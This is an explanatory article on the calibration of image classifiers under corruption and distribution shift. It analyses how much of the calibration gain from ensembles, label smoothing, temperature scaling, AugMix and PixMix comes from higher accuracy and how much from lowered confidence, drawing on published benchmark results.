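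Abe and colleagues matched ensembles and single networks on their calibration on ordinary images, not on accuracy, so this result does not show that equally accurate classifiers are equally well calibrated under corruption. Their closest test of that compared one ensemble with one wider network on CIFAR-10.1, whose images are not corrupted. Accuracy was 86.10% for the ensemble and 86.26% for the single network, and both had an all-class Brier score of about 0.210. Their calibration was probably similar too, although a difference in refinement could have offset a difference in calibration in the Brier score.

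Ensembles also change confidence directly. Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty is then equal to the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3:

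- The members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, with an average of 0.30.
- The variance of their predictions is 0.18.
- The ensemble gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so its uncertainty is 0.48.

The members predict different classes with 90% and 70% confidence, but the ensemble's confidence is only 60%. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. The disagreement also improves the Brier score. If the class predicted with 90% confidence is correct, the members' all-class Brier scores average 0.50 and the ensemble's is 0.32.

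An ensemble's calibration gain therefore does not come only from its accuracy gain. This fits the results of Zamyatin and colleagues, whose ensemble had a much lower ECE than its small accuracy gain could explain. It is also consistent with the finding that a good single network can do as well as an ensemble, since a better network may differ from a weaker one in both accuracy and confidence.

Abe and colleagues found that members of an ensemble disagree more on shifted images mostly because each member is less certain. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted images. Disagreement may therefore add little to an ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar input. The pattern was less consistent for artificial corruptions. For example, one CIFAR-10 ensemble showed considerably more disagreement than expected under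 the strongest Gaussian noise.

### Evidence from thousands of architectures

Comparisons of well-known networks may leave out designs that performed badly and never became popular. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using a collection built for research on automated network design. The collection contains 6,466 distinct arrangements of layers and 32,768 combinations of layer widths, each trained on three sets of images, for a total of 117,702 networks.

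Among the layer arrangements with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy went with lower ECE, but this pattern did not hold across all the arrangements. This may be because the accurate networks had similar confidence. A network with 94% accuracy and an ECE of 4 points has a mean confidence of about 98% if it is overconfident at every confidence level. If the other accurate networks are about as confident, each extra point of accuracy would lower ECE by almost one point. Less accurate networks may differ more in confidence, which would hide this effect.

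A design's calibration ranking also changed with the dataset and with temperature scaling. The ranking of designs by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with their ranking on CIFAR-100, although the two sets contain similar small photographs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling was close to zero.

Tao and colleagues measured ECE on clean images. They used corrupted images to measure accuracy and the ability to detect unfamiliar input, so their study does not directly test calibration on corrupted images. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, accuracy under shot noise, snow and other corruptions was strongly correlated with ECE on clean images. For most of these measures, the correlation disappeared when they included the top 4,000 designs.

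### Mixed results from medical images

The more recent *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) also found no general rule linking accuracy to calibration. It tested models that link images with text, using retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. It studied shifts between medical datasets, which can differ in equipment and patients, so it doesn't directly test corrupted photographs either.

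For each combination of pretrained network and calibration method, they computed the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets. With temperature scaling, higher accuracy often went with lower ECE. With a method that penalises scores outside the original model's range, higher accuracy consistently went with higher ECE. These correlations are weak evidence, since there were only four retina datasets and two chest X-ray datasets. With two datasets, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless accuracy or ECE is the same on both. Like the power laws, the correlations describe how results change from one set of images to another, not what happens when a model improves.

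Their comparison of prompt-tuning methods is more useful here because it tests different methods on the same images. Prompt tuning adapts a pretrained model by training a small set of added parameters while keeping the rest fixed. The table gives averages over the four retina datasets, with no shift between training and test data.

| Prompt-tuning method | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HiCroPL | 75.5% | 3.5 |
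| PromptSRC | 72.0% | 11.5 |
| MaPLe | 69.3% | 5.4 |
| CoOp | 69.2% | 4.4 |
| KgCoOp | 68.1% | 4.8 |
| ProGrad | 66.3% | 23.1 |

The most accurate method was also the best calibrated, and the least accurate was the worst calibrated. But PromptSRC had the second-highest accuracy and the second-highest expected calibration error (ECE). Switching from CoOp to PromptSRC would raise accuracy by almost 3 points and ECE by 7 points.

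Changing a single setting could have a similar effect. Sharifdeen and colleagues developed a training penalty, part of which widens the gap between the score of the correct class and the others. When they tripled the strength of that part, average accuracy on the retina datasets rose from 69.1% to 70.5%, but the ECE also rose, from 3.4 to 6.8 points.

Under a shift between retina datasets, the penalty at its original strength lowered one vision transformer's ECE from 33.7 to 20.1 points, while its accuracy rose only from 32.9% to 33.4%. If the model was overconfident in every bin and its mean confidence had stayed fixed, that accuracy gain would have lowered the ECE by about half a point.

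## Can calibration error fall without any gain in accuracy?

Temperature scaling can lower calibration error without improving accuracy. In some networks, calibration error falls even as corruption makes them less accurate, because they are underconfident on clean images and corruption reduces their underconfidence. A training method that lowers confidence can therefore look well calibrated on a corruption benchmark without making the classifier more accurate.

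### Newer networks on corrupted images

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six networks trained on ImageNet. The three older designs are ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin Transformer, which applies attention within small windows of the image. The three newer ones are ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of images before they learned to classify. Hekler and colleagues used all 19 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, the standard 15 and four additional ones, at five severities. They fitted the temperature on a tenth of the clean test images and excluded the corrupted copies of those images from the results.

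On clean images, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. All three newer networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%, more than nine points below its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

Hekler and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in the newer networks, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues had found. But after temperature scaling corrected the overall level of confidence, ConvNeXt was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than ViT. Its poor calibration score on clean images had come mostly from confidence that was too low overall.

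All six networks lost accuracy as corruption became stronger, but ECE rose in the older networks and fell in the newer ones. The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Compared with the original images, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

### How corruption cancels underconfidence

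Corruption usually lowers both accuracy and confidence, but it lowers accuracy more. Let *g*₀ be the confidence gap on clean images, *L* the number of points of accuracy lost to corruption, and *r* the number of points of confidence lost for each point of accuracy. Then

$$\text{gap} = g_0 + (1-r)\,L$$

If *r* is below 1, the gap rises as accuracy falls. A classifier that starts out overconfident becomes more so. If it starts out underconfident, the gap first moves towards zero, and then the classifier becomes overconfident.

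The table shows an invented classifier with 86% accuracy and 76% mean confidence on clean images, so *g*₀ is −10 points, and *r* is set to 0.5. It also shows a recalibrated version whose confidence is 10 points higher throughout. This is a simplification, since temperature scaling changes confidence by different amounts on different images. The ECE is the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, assuming all bins err in the same direction.

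| Severity | Accuracy | Confidence, original | ECE, original (points) | Confidence, recalibrated | ECE, recalibrated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 86% | 76% | 10 | 86% | 0 |
| 1 | 82% | 74% | 8 | 84% | 2 |
| 2 | 78% | 72% | 6 | 82% | 4 |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 3 | 79% | 7 |
| 4 | 62% | 64% | 2 | 74% | 12 |
| 5 | 50% | 58% | 8 | 68% | 18 |

The original classifier's ECE falls from 10 points to 2 while its accuracy falls by 24 points. Its ECE averages 5.4 points over the five severities, compared with 8.6 for the recalibrated version. An evaluation that reported only this average would favour the original, even though both versions make the same predictions and their confidence falls at the same rate.

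Recalibration starts to do harm before the original classifier becomes overconfident. The original stays underconfident until its accuracy falls to 66%, but its ECE is lower than the recalibrated version's once accuracy drops below 76%. At 76%, corruption has cancelled half of the original's underconfidence, so the original is 5 points underconfident and the recalibrated version is 5 points overconfident.

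Hekler and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of the newer networks at severities 1 and 2, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Three recalibration methods more elaborate than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at those severities. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts, yet recalibration raised its ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The same would happen in the example to a network that had lost more than half, but not all, of its underconfidence.

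ResNet and ViT were not underconfident before recalibration. It lowered their ECE on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though by less on ImageNet-A, where the shift is larger.

### The same architecture with different confidence

An earlier comparison suggests that underconfidence is not specific to particular architectures. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested a different trained version of ConvNeXt, the same size as the one above, and a Swin Transformer of similar size. They used the two photograph sets already described, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions.

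| Test set | Swin, accuracy | Swin, ECE (points) | ConvNeXt, accuracy | ConvNeXt, ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.7% | 8.4 | 85.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.7% | 4.9 | 75.4% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.6% | 2.2 | 62.5% | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.7% | 8.8 | 52.6% | 8.3 |
| Sketches | 45.1% | 7.8 | 48.6% | 8.9 |

Here ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images was less than a third of the 9.4 points that Hekler and colleagues measured. They had grouped Swin with the older networks whose ECE rises under shift, but here Swin's ECE fell and then rose.

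Pinto and colleagues do not report whether Swin was underconfident, but its results fit the formula. If it was underconfident in every bin on the first two test sets, its mean confidence fell from 76.3% to 69.8% while its accuracy fell by 10 points, so *r* is about 0.65. Mean confidence should then equal accuracy at about 61%, close to Swin's accuracy on ImageNet-R, where its ECE was lowest. The match is only suggestive, because these test sets contain different images and do not form a scale of severity.

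Hekler and colleagues also have evidence that training matters more than architecture. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images. This time ECE rose together with classification error in all four, including the two newer designs. They attribute the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images. But they did not test the possible causes separately, and the skin and ImageNet experiments differed in image content and number of classes as well as in training.

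### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, a common training technique, directly produces underconfidence. A classifier normally learns from targets that give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing spreads a small share of that probability, λ, evenly across all the classes. With 1,000 classes and λ = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.9001 and each other class 0.0001. A network that matched these targets would be about 90% confident even if all its predictions were right. Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of images and their labels, also softens targets.

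*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reported that label smoothing reduces ECE and can calibrate a network without temperature scaling. In one experiment, label smoothing with λ = 0.1 lowered a network's ECE to 0.035. The network was overconfident when trained on ordinary targets, so lowering its confidence improved its calibration. Minderer and colleagues later argued that lowering confidence this way does not improve calibration in general.

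Versions of EfficientNet-B4 were trained with different amounts of smoothing and tested on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, the versions with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The results for ResNets were similar.

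This experiment is closely relevant to whether a calibration gain is real, because the networks share an architecture and differ only in their training targets. Smoothing appeared to make networks more robust under corruption, but the advantage came from the smoothed networks' lower starting confidence. After temperature scaling removed that difference, smoothing was a disadvantage.

Label smoothing may also explain why the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident. It was the only strongly underconfident family that Minderer and colleagues compared, and the only one trained with label smoothing. They did not retrain it without smoothing, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

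### Better calibrated, or suited to harder images?

Minderer and colleagues conclude that underconfident networks of this kind are "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift". They are well calibrated at one level of difficulty and less well calibrated on easier images. A network that is better calibrated in general would have suitable confidence on both clean and corrupted images, so its confidence would have to fall about as fast as its accuracy as corruption increases.

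In the formula, the starting gap *g*₀ and the rate *r* represent these two properties. Lowering confidence everywhere reduces *g*₀, which helps on images hard enough to make the classifier overconfident and hurts on the rest. Raising *r* makes confidence follow accuracy more closely. If the invented classifier started with a gap of zero and had *r* = 0.9, it would be perfectly calibrated on clean images and its ECE would be only 3.6 points at severity 5.

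The newer networks may have some of this second advantage too. Hekler and colleagues found that these networks' confidence rose less relative to accuracy under shift, and that after recalibration they still had lower ECE than the older networks, even under severe shift. A lower starting confidence can't explain an advantage that remains after recalibration. Under the formula, this advantage could come from confidence that followed accuracy more closely (a higher *r*) or from a smaller loss of accuracy (a smaller *L*). In the second case, part of the newer networks' calibration advantage would follow from accuracy.

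Classifiers with similar calibration on clean images can differ widely in calibration on corrupted ones. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of satellite-image models, compares networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where all the networks received the same colour images, the two groups had almost the same average ECE on clean images, 0.023 and 0.024. Under simulated cloud at severity 3, the average was 0.44 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for the others. The first group's internal representations changed less under corruption, although they lost just as much of the information needed for classification. This may be why those networks' confidence stayed too high.

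The same study tested a final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can assign more uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. This layer roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Even a method meant to detect unfamiliar images can therefore improve calibration at one level of corruption and worsen it at another.

Such a trade can still be worthwhile. If a camera nearly always produces badly blurred pictures, its users gain little from good calibration on sharp ones. Underconfidence is also often the safer error, as Hekler and colleagues note for medicine. With the earlier losses of 10 for an error and 1 for a referral to a physician, the threshold for accepting a prediction is 90% confidence. If a classifier gives 85% confidence to predictions that are correct 95% of the time, the user rejects them and loses 1 per image instead of 0.5. The loss from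 an unnecessary referral is at most 1, whereas the loss from an accepted error is 10. But a classifier that is 10 points underconfident on ordinary images could send physicians many cases that it would have classified correctly.

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, argue that label smoothing and similar penalties reduce ECE only by lowering confidence, which also brings the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together. In one of their examples, label smoothing lowered ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 points, but the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 90% to 78%. Most of the calibration methods they tested had the same drawback under natural shifts. Temperature scaling usually has much less effect on this ranking, because it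 applies one fixed adjustment after training.

### Evidence from natural shifts

The most extensive evidence on methods that lower confidence comes from natural shifts, not synthetic corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight classification tasks. The shifts included new subtypes of familiar animals and objects, cameras in new places, different mammography scanners and different ways of staining tissue. They compared five training methods:

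- ordinary training
- label smoothing, with λ = 0.05
- entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over more classes
- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently
- label smoothing and entropy regularisation together

For networks trained from scratch, the last method gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks before any recalibration. On two of them, Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. The five methods had similar balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), so a gain in accuracy is unlikely to explain these results. Neither label smoothing nor entropy regularisation alone was as consistent.

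The combination also had the lowest Brier score on six of the eight tasks. The Brier score includes refinement, the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, so any loss of refinement on those tasks was too small to cancel the calibration gain. This is more encouraging than what Singh and colleagues found, although some refinement could still have been lost.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on unshifted images. When Roschewitz and colleagues started from large pretrained models instead, the combined method was best calibrated under shift on six of the eight tasks, but on three of those six it was worse calibrated on unshifted images. Ensembles trained this way were better calibrated under shift on every task but worse on unshifted images on five. A method that mainly lowers confidence would produce this pattern. After recalibration, no training method consistently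 beat ordinary training, which also suggests that the method mainly lowers confidence.

Roschewitz and colleagues improved single networks' calibration under shift without changing any prediction, so accuracy stayed exactly the same. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the temperature. This sometimes made the networks' calibration much worse on unshifted images. It often made ensembles' calibration worse even under shift, possibly because averaging had already lowered their confidence and the texture images lowered it further.

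These results come from natural shifts and may not carry over to noise, blur and the other synthetic corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues warn of the converse, that findings on synthetic corruptions do not always hold for natural shifts. A new scanner does not necessarily make images harder to classify. Some of the shifts also change how common each class is, which adding noise or blur to a fixed test set does not. Each task has one unshifted and one shifted test set instead of five severities, so the results cannot show at what level of difficulty a method goes from underconfident to overconfident.

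## How much of AugMix's calibration gain does its accuracy gain account for?

AugMix makes networks much more accurate and much better calibrated on corrupted images, and its accuracy gain is large enough to account for most of the calibration gain. Some other training methods improve calibration far more than accuracy, so they probably lower confidence as well. The main evidence is two tables that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019. Later repetitions also report the ECE, which is easier to interpret than the tables' RMS calibration error.

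### How AugMix works

AugMix creates altered copies of each training image:

1. It makes three versions of the image and applies a random chain of one to three operations to each. The nine possible operations are rotation, shifts and shears in two directions, and four changes to pixel values, such as reducing the number of shades.
2. It averages the three versions pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
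3. It blends the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but the blending limits this. Each copy keeps the original image's label, whereas Mixup blends labels as well as images.

The network sees the original and two such copies, and a consistency loss penalises it for treating them differently. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its predicted probabilities for the three images, and *M* their average. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

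$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\bigr]$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "frog" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40% for the three images. The average is 70% and the penalty is about 0.11. The penalty is zero whenever all three probabilities are equal, whether they are 70% or 99%, so the loss rewards agreement rather than low confidence. It could still lower confidence indirectly, by pulling a confident prediction for the original towards less certain ones for the copies.

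Both the mixing and the consistency loss improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet (a residual network with extra filters per layer) had an error of 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random chains alone. Adding mixing reduced the error to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it further to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report calibration error for these partial versions, so the comparison does not show which component affects confidence.

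They removed operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur.

### The two gains side by side

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four architectures with each of seven methods. Standard training uses only random flips and crops. Cutout hides a random square of each image, and CutMix replaces part of an image with a piece of another and mixes the labels in proportion. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations that an automated search selected, but the study excluded operations that overlap with the corruptions. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to make the network fail.

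The table gives averages over the four architectures on CIFAR-10-C. Both gains are in percentage points relative to standard training.

| Method | Classification error | RMS calibration error | Accuracy gain | Calibration gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 23.0 | – | – |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 11.4 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| AutoAugment | 26.0% | 17.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
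| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 11.9 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Cutout | 30.2% | 22.5 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| CutMix | 30.3% | 19.6 | −1.3 | 3.4 |

AugMix has the largest calibration gain, but it is the only method whose calibration gain is smaller than its accuracy gain. Adversarial training achieves about three quarters of AugMix's calibration gain with about a ninth of AugMix's accuracy gain, so higher accuracy can explain only a small part of the improvement in calibration from adversarial training. CutMix improves average calibration while making the networks slightly less accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain its calibration gain.

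The averages hide large differences between architectures. The next table compares standard training with AugMix on each.

| Architecture | Error, standard | Error, AugMix | RMS, standard | RMS, AugMix | Accuracy gain | Calibration gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 30.8% | 15.0% | 21.2 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 12.7% | 26.7 | 11.7 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 11.2% | 27.6 | 8.7 | 15.7 | 18.9 |
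| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 10.9% | 16.4 | 8.3 | 16.6 | 8.1 |

The accuracy gains are all within about 2 points of each other, but the calibration gains range from 8.1 to 18.9 points, so the close match between the two averages is partly a coincidence. Much of the variation in calibration gains comes from differences between the networks with standard training. Wide ResNet and ResNeXt then had almost the same classification error, but their calibration errors differed by 11 points. With AugMix, their calibration errors were nearly equal. Some of this variation may be chance, since the published figures have no error bars.

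CutMix improved calibration on average, but its effect also varied by architecture. It improved Wide ResNet's calibration by 9.8 points but worsened ResNeXt's by 3.2. Adversarial training improved calibration in all four architectures, by 4.8 to 17.0 points.

### What RMS calibration error can show

Hendrycks and colleagues did not report mean confidence, and it can't be worked out from the change in RMS calibration error. The squared RMS error is the square of the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, plus the variance of that gap across bins, and either could have changed. For Wide ResNet with standard training, accuracy was 73.1%, so mean confidence can't have exceeded it by more than 26.9 points. The RMS calibration error was 27.6, so some of it must have come from variance across bins.

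The accuracy-only prediction for AugMix therefore depends on how much of the original 23.0 points came from the gap. The table is calculated as if the four-architecture average were a single network and AugMix had raised its accuracy by 16.5 points without changing mean confidence or the variance across bins.

| Original confidence gap | Gap after the accuracy gain | Predicted RMS error | Predicted calibration gain |
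|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| 22 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 8.6 |

The measured RMS calibration error was 8.5, and the measured calibration gain was 14.5. If the original gap was 22 points or more, the accuracy gain accounts for nearly all or more than all of the calibration gain. If the gap was 18 points, the accuracy gain accounts for about 60%. These shares may be underestimates, because a more accurate network could also have smaller differences between bins.

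A later experiment suggests a plausible value for the gap. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) reported an ECE of 13.5 and an RMS calibration error of 15.4 for a ResNeXt with standard training, tested on CIFAR-10-C. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its gap equaled the ECE, which is 88% of the RMS error. At the same ratio, an RMS error of 23.0 implies a gap of about 20 points, so accuracy would account for about three quarters of AugMix's gain. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from one network and could differ in the other architectures.

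The same estimate implies that mean confidence fell with three other methods, because a network's confidence gap can't be larger than its RMS calibration error. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.8 points, which alone would have reduced a 20-point gap to 18.2. Its RMS error was only 11.9, so mean confidence must have fallen by at least 6 points. By the same reasoning, it fell by at least 3 points with Mixup and almost 2 with CutMix. With AugMix, if mean confidence had stayed the same, the gap would be 3.5 points, well within its RMS error of 8.5. Its result therefore doesn't require a fall in confidence, although the figures don't rule one out.

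### Repetitions that report ECE

Stickland and Murray also trained a ResNeXt with AugMix but without its consistency loss. On CIFAR-10-C, this reduced classification error from 26.5% to 13.2% and ECE from 13.5 to 5.4. If the networks trained with and without AugMix were both overconfident in every bin, mean confidence rose from 87.0% to 92.2%. In that case, calibration improved because accuracy rose by 13.3 points and confidence by only 5.2.

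In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), Wen, Jerfel and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles of four networks and BatchEnsembles, whose four members share most of their weights. One of the researchers had also worked on AugMix. The table compares each network or ensemble with and without AugMix. Its last column is again calculated by assuming overconfidence in every bin.

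| Network and test set | Accuracy gain | Fall in ECE | Implied change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10-C | 13.3 | 8.1 | +5.2 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | 12.3 | 4.2 | +8.1 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10-C | 12.0 | 10.3 | +1.7 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100-C | 13.0 | 12.0 | +1.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble, CIFAR-10-C | 12.7 | 6.5 | +6.2 |
| Ordinary ensemble, CIFAR-100-C | 14.1 | 7.1 | +7.0 |

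In all six comparisons, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose. One would expect this if the accuracy gain were responsible for the calibration gain and confidence rose somewhat as the networks made fewer mistakes. It fits Wen and colleagues' argument that AugMix should not reduce confidence, because it leaves the labels unchanged.

The implied changes in confidence could be too high. Where an AugMix network was underconfident on mildly corrupted images, its mean confidence was lower than the calculation assumes. For ResNeXt on CIFAR-10-C, mean confidence might even have stayed the same, and the remaining ECE of 5.4 might come from overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others.

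The other accuracy-only prediction holds confidence fixed separately for correct and wrong answers, so mean confidence can rise as accuracy does. It would match ResNeXt's result on CIFAR-10-C only if the standard network had been about 39 points more confident when right than when wrong. If the difference was smaller, accuracy alone would have reduced the gap by more than the ECE fell.

### Evidence that AugMix also changes confidence

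AugMix also improved calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images, where it hardly changed accuracy. Averaged over the four original architectures, classification error fell from 5.4% to 5.1%, while RMS calibration error fell from 5.7 to 3.6. The All Convolutional Network's calibration error fell from 5.4 to 2.2 even though its classification error rose from 6.1% to 6.5%, so accuracy can't explain that improvement.

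This effect is small compared with the 14.5-point gain on corrupted images, and it isn't specific to AugMix. Cutout, CutMix and AutoAugment reduced calibration error on clean images to between 4.2 and 4.7, but their errors on corrupted images remained between 17.4 and 22.5. A method can therefore improve calibration on clean images without improving it much on corrupted ones.

AugMix has also improved calibration less consistently on clean images than on corrupted ones. In the original results, ResNeXt's clean calibration error was 3.0 with and without AugMix. Stickland and Murray found that ECE rose slightly for the same architecture, from 1.25 to 1.44. Wen and colleagues found that adding AugMix to ordinary ensembles lowered clean ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.78 to 0.59 but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 2.1 to 5.1. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) reports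 more favourable results on CIFAR-10, where AugMix improved both ECE and RMS calibration error averaged over five architectures, although AutoAugment improved them more.

Mixup and adversarial training behave differently on clean images. In the original experiments, Mixup raised average clean calibration error from 5.7 to 13.9, although its classification error was only 5.2%. At that accuracy, overconfidence alone could produce a gap of at most 5.2 points between confidence and accuracy, so the networks were probably underconfident. Wen and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-100 that Mixup makes networks underconfident. Adversarial training raised clean calibration error to 11.0 and classification error to 17.3%. On corrupted images, both methods had much lower calibration error than standard training, which is the usual pattern when a method lowers confidence everywhere.

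When AugMix was combined with an ensemble, RMS calibration error on ImageNet-C stayed nearly flat as corruption severity increased, while classification error rose. Confidence must therefore have fallen along with accuracy. But ensembling also lowers confidence, so it is unclear from this result how much AugMix contributed.

### The same networks on different corruptions

Even without the overlapping operations, AugMix's training images somewhat resemble the test images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) points out that averaging shifted copies of an image produces an effect similar to motion blur. It also finds that solarizing, one of AugMix's operations, resembles impulse noise because both insert brightly coloured pixels.

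To test how much this matters, they made new corruptions that look different from the standard ones but are about equally difficult for a network with standard training. That network's error was 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 27.1% on the new set, whereas AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%. AugMix still helped, but part of its advantage depended on its operations resembling the standard corruptions.

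Given this difference, AugMix's calibration gain should be smaller on the new corruptions if it comes from accuracy. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, measured calibration on both sets while comparing AugMix with their own augmentation method, PixMix.

PixMix repeatedly mixes an image, by addition or multiplication, with altered copies of itself or with complex patterns. The patterns are fractals and feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. The mixed image keeps the original image's label. The comparison used one Wide ResNet and ran AugMix without its consistency loss. The table gives gains over standard training.

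| Method and dataset | Accuracy gain, standard corruptions | Calibration gain, standard corruptions | Accuracy gain, new corruptions | Calibration gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-10 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| AugMix, CIFAR-100 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-100 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 15.3 | 22.0 |

AugMix's accuracy and calibration gains were both smaller on the new corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gain was 4.0 points smaller and the calibration gain 3.5 points smaller. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 3.8 and 4.0 points. The networks were the same in both tests, and standard training had similar calibration error on both sets of corruptions, so this is good evidence that AugMix's calibration gain largely follows its accuracy gain.

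On a similar set of new corruptions for ImageNet, however, AugMix's calibration gain was larger than its accuracy gain. It lowered a ResNet-50's RMS calibration error by 5.7 points, from 20.7 to 15.0, and its classification error by 4.5 points, from 61.0% to 56.5%. This suggests that AugMix may also have lowered the model's confidence, although a change in the variance across bins could have contributed to the calibration gain.

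### PixMix's calibration gain

PixMix's calibration gain depends less on accuracy. On the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, its accuracy gain was 4.1 points smaller than on the standard ones, but its calibration gain was only 1.9 points smaller. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 4.2 and 1.1 points. Its calibration gains were also larger than its accuracy gains in all four comparisons.

On standard CIFAR-10-C, PixMix reduced classification error from 26.4% to 9.5% and RMS calibration error from 22.7 to 3.7. If the gap between mean confidence and accuracy was again 88% of the RMS error, it was about 19.9 points before PixMix. If mean confidence then stayed fixed, the 16.9-point accuracy gain would reduce the gap to 3.0 points, which is possible with an RMS error of 3.7. The accuracy gain alone could therefore explain this result. On the new corruptions, the same calculation leaves a gap of 6.8 points,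 more than the measured RMS error of 5.3, so mean confidence probably fell by at least 1.5 points.

Higher accuracy still probably accounts for a large part of PixMix's calibration improvement. By contrast, Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about images outside its classes, reduced RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 22.7 to 13.0 while raising accuracy by only 1.3 points. With one version of adversarial training on ImageNet, classification error on the new corruptions rose from 61.0% to 68.0%, yet RMS calibration error fell from 20.7 to 15.1.

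*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) repeated the ImageNet-C comparison with a ResNet-50. RMS calibration error was 12.0 with standard training, 8.1 with AugMix and 7.2 with PixMix. The earlier PixMix experiments had given 12.0, 9.2 and 6.3, so both methods again improved calibration, but the difference between them was smaller. These figures can't be compared directly with the published ImageNet-C accuracy gains, because those are measured relative to AlexNet's error rather than in percentage points.

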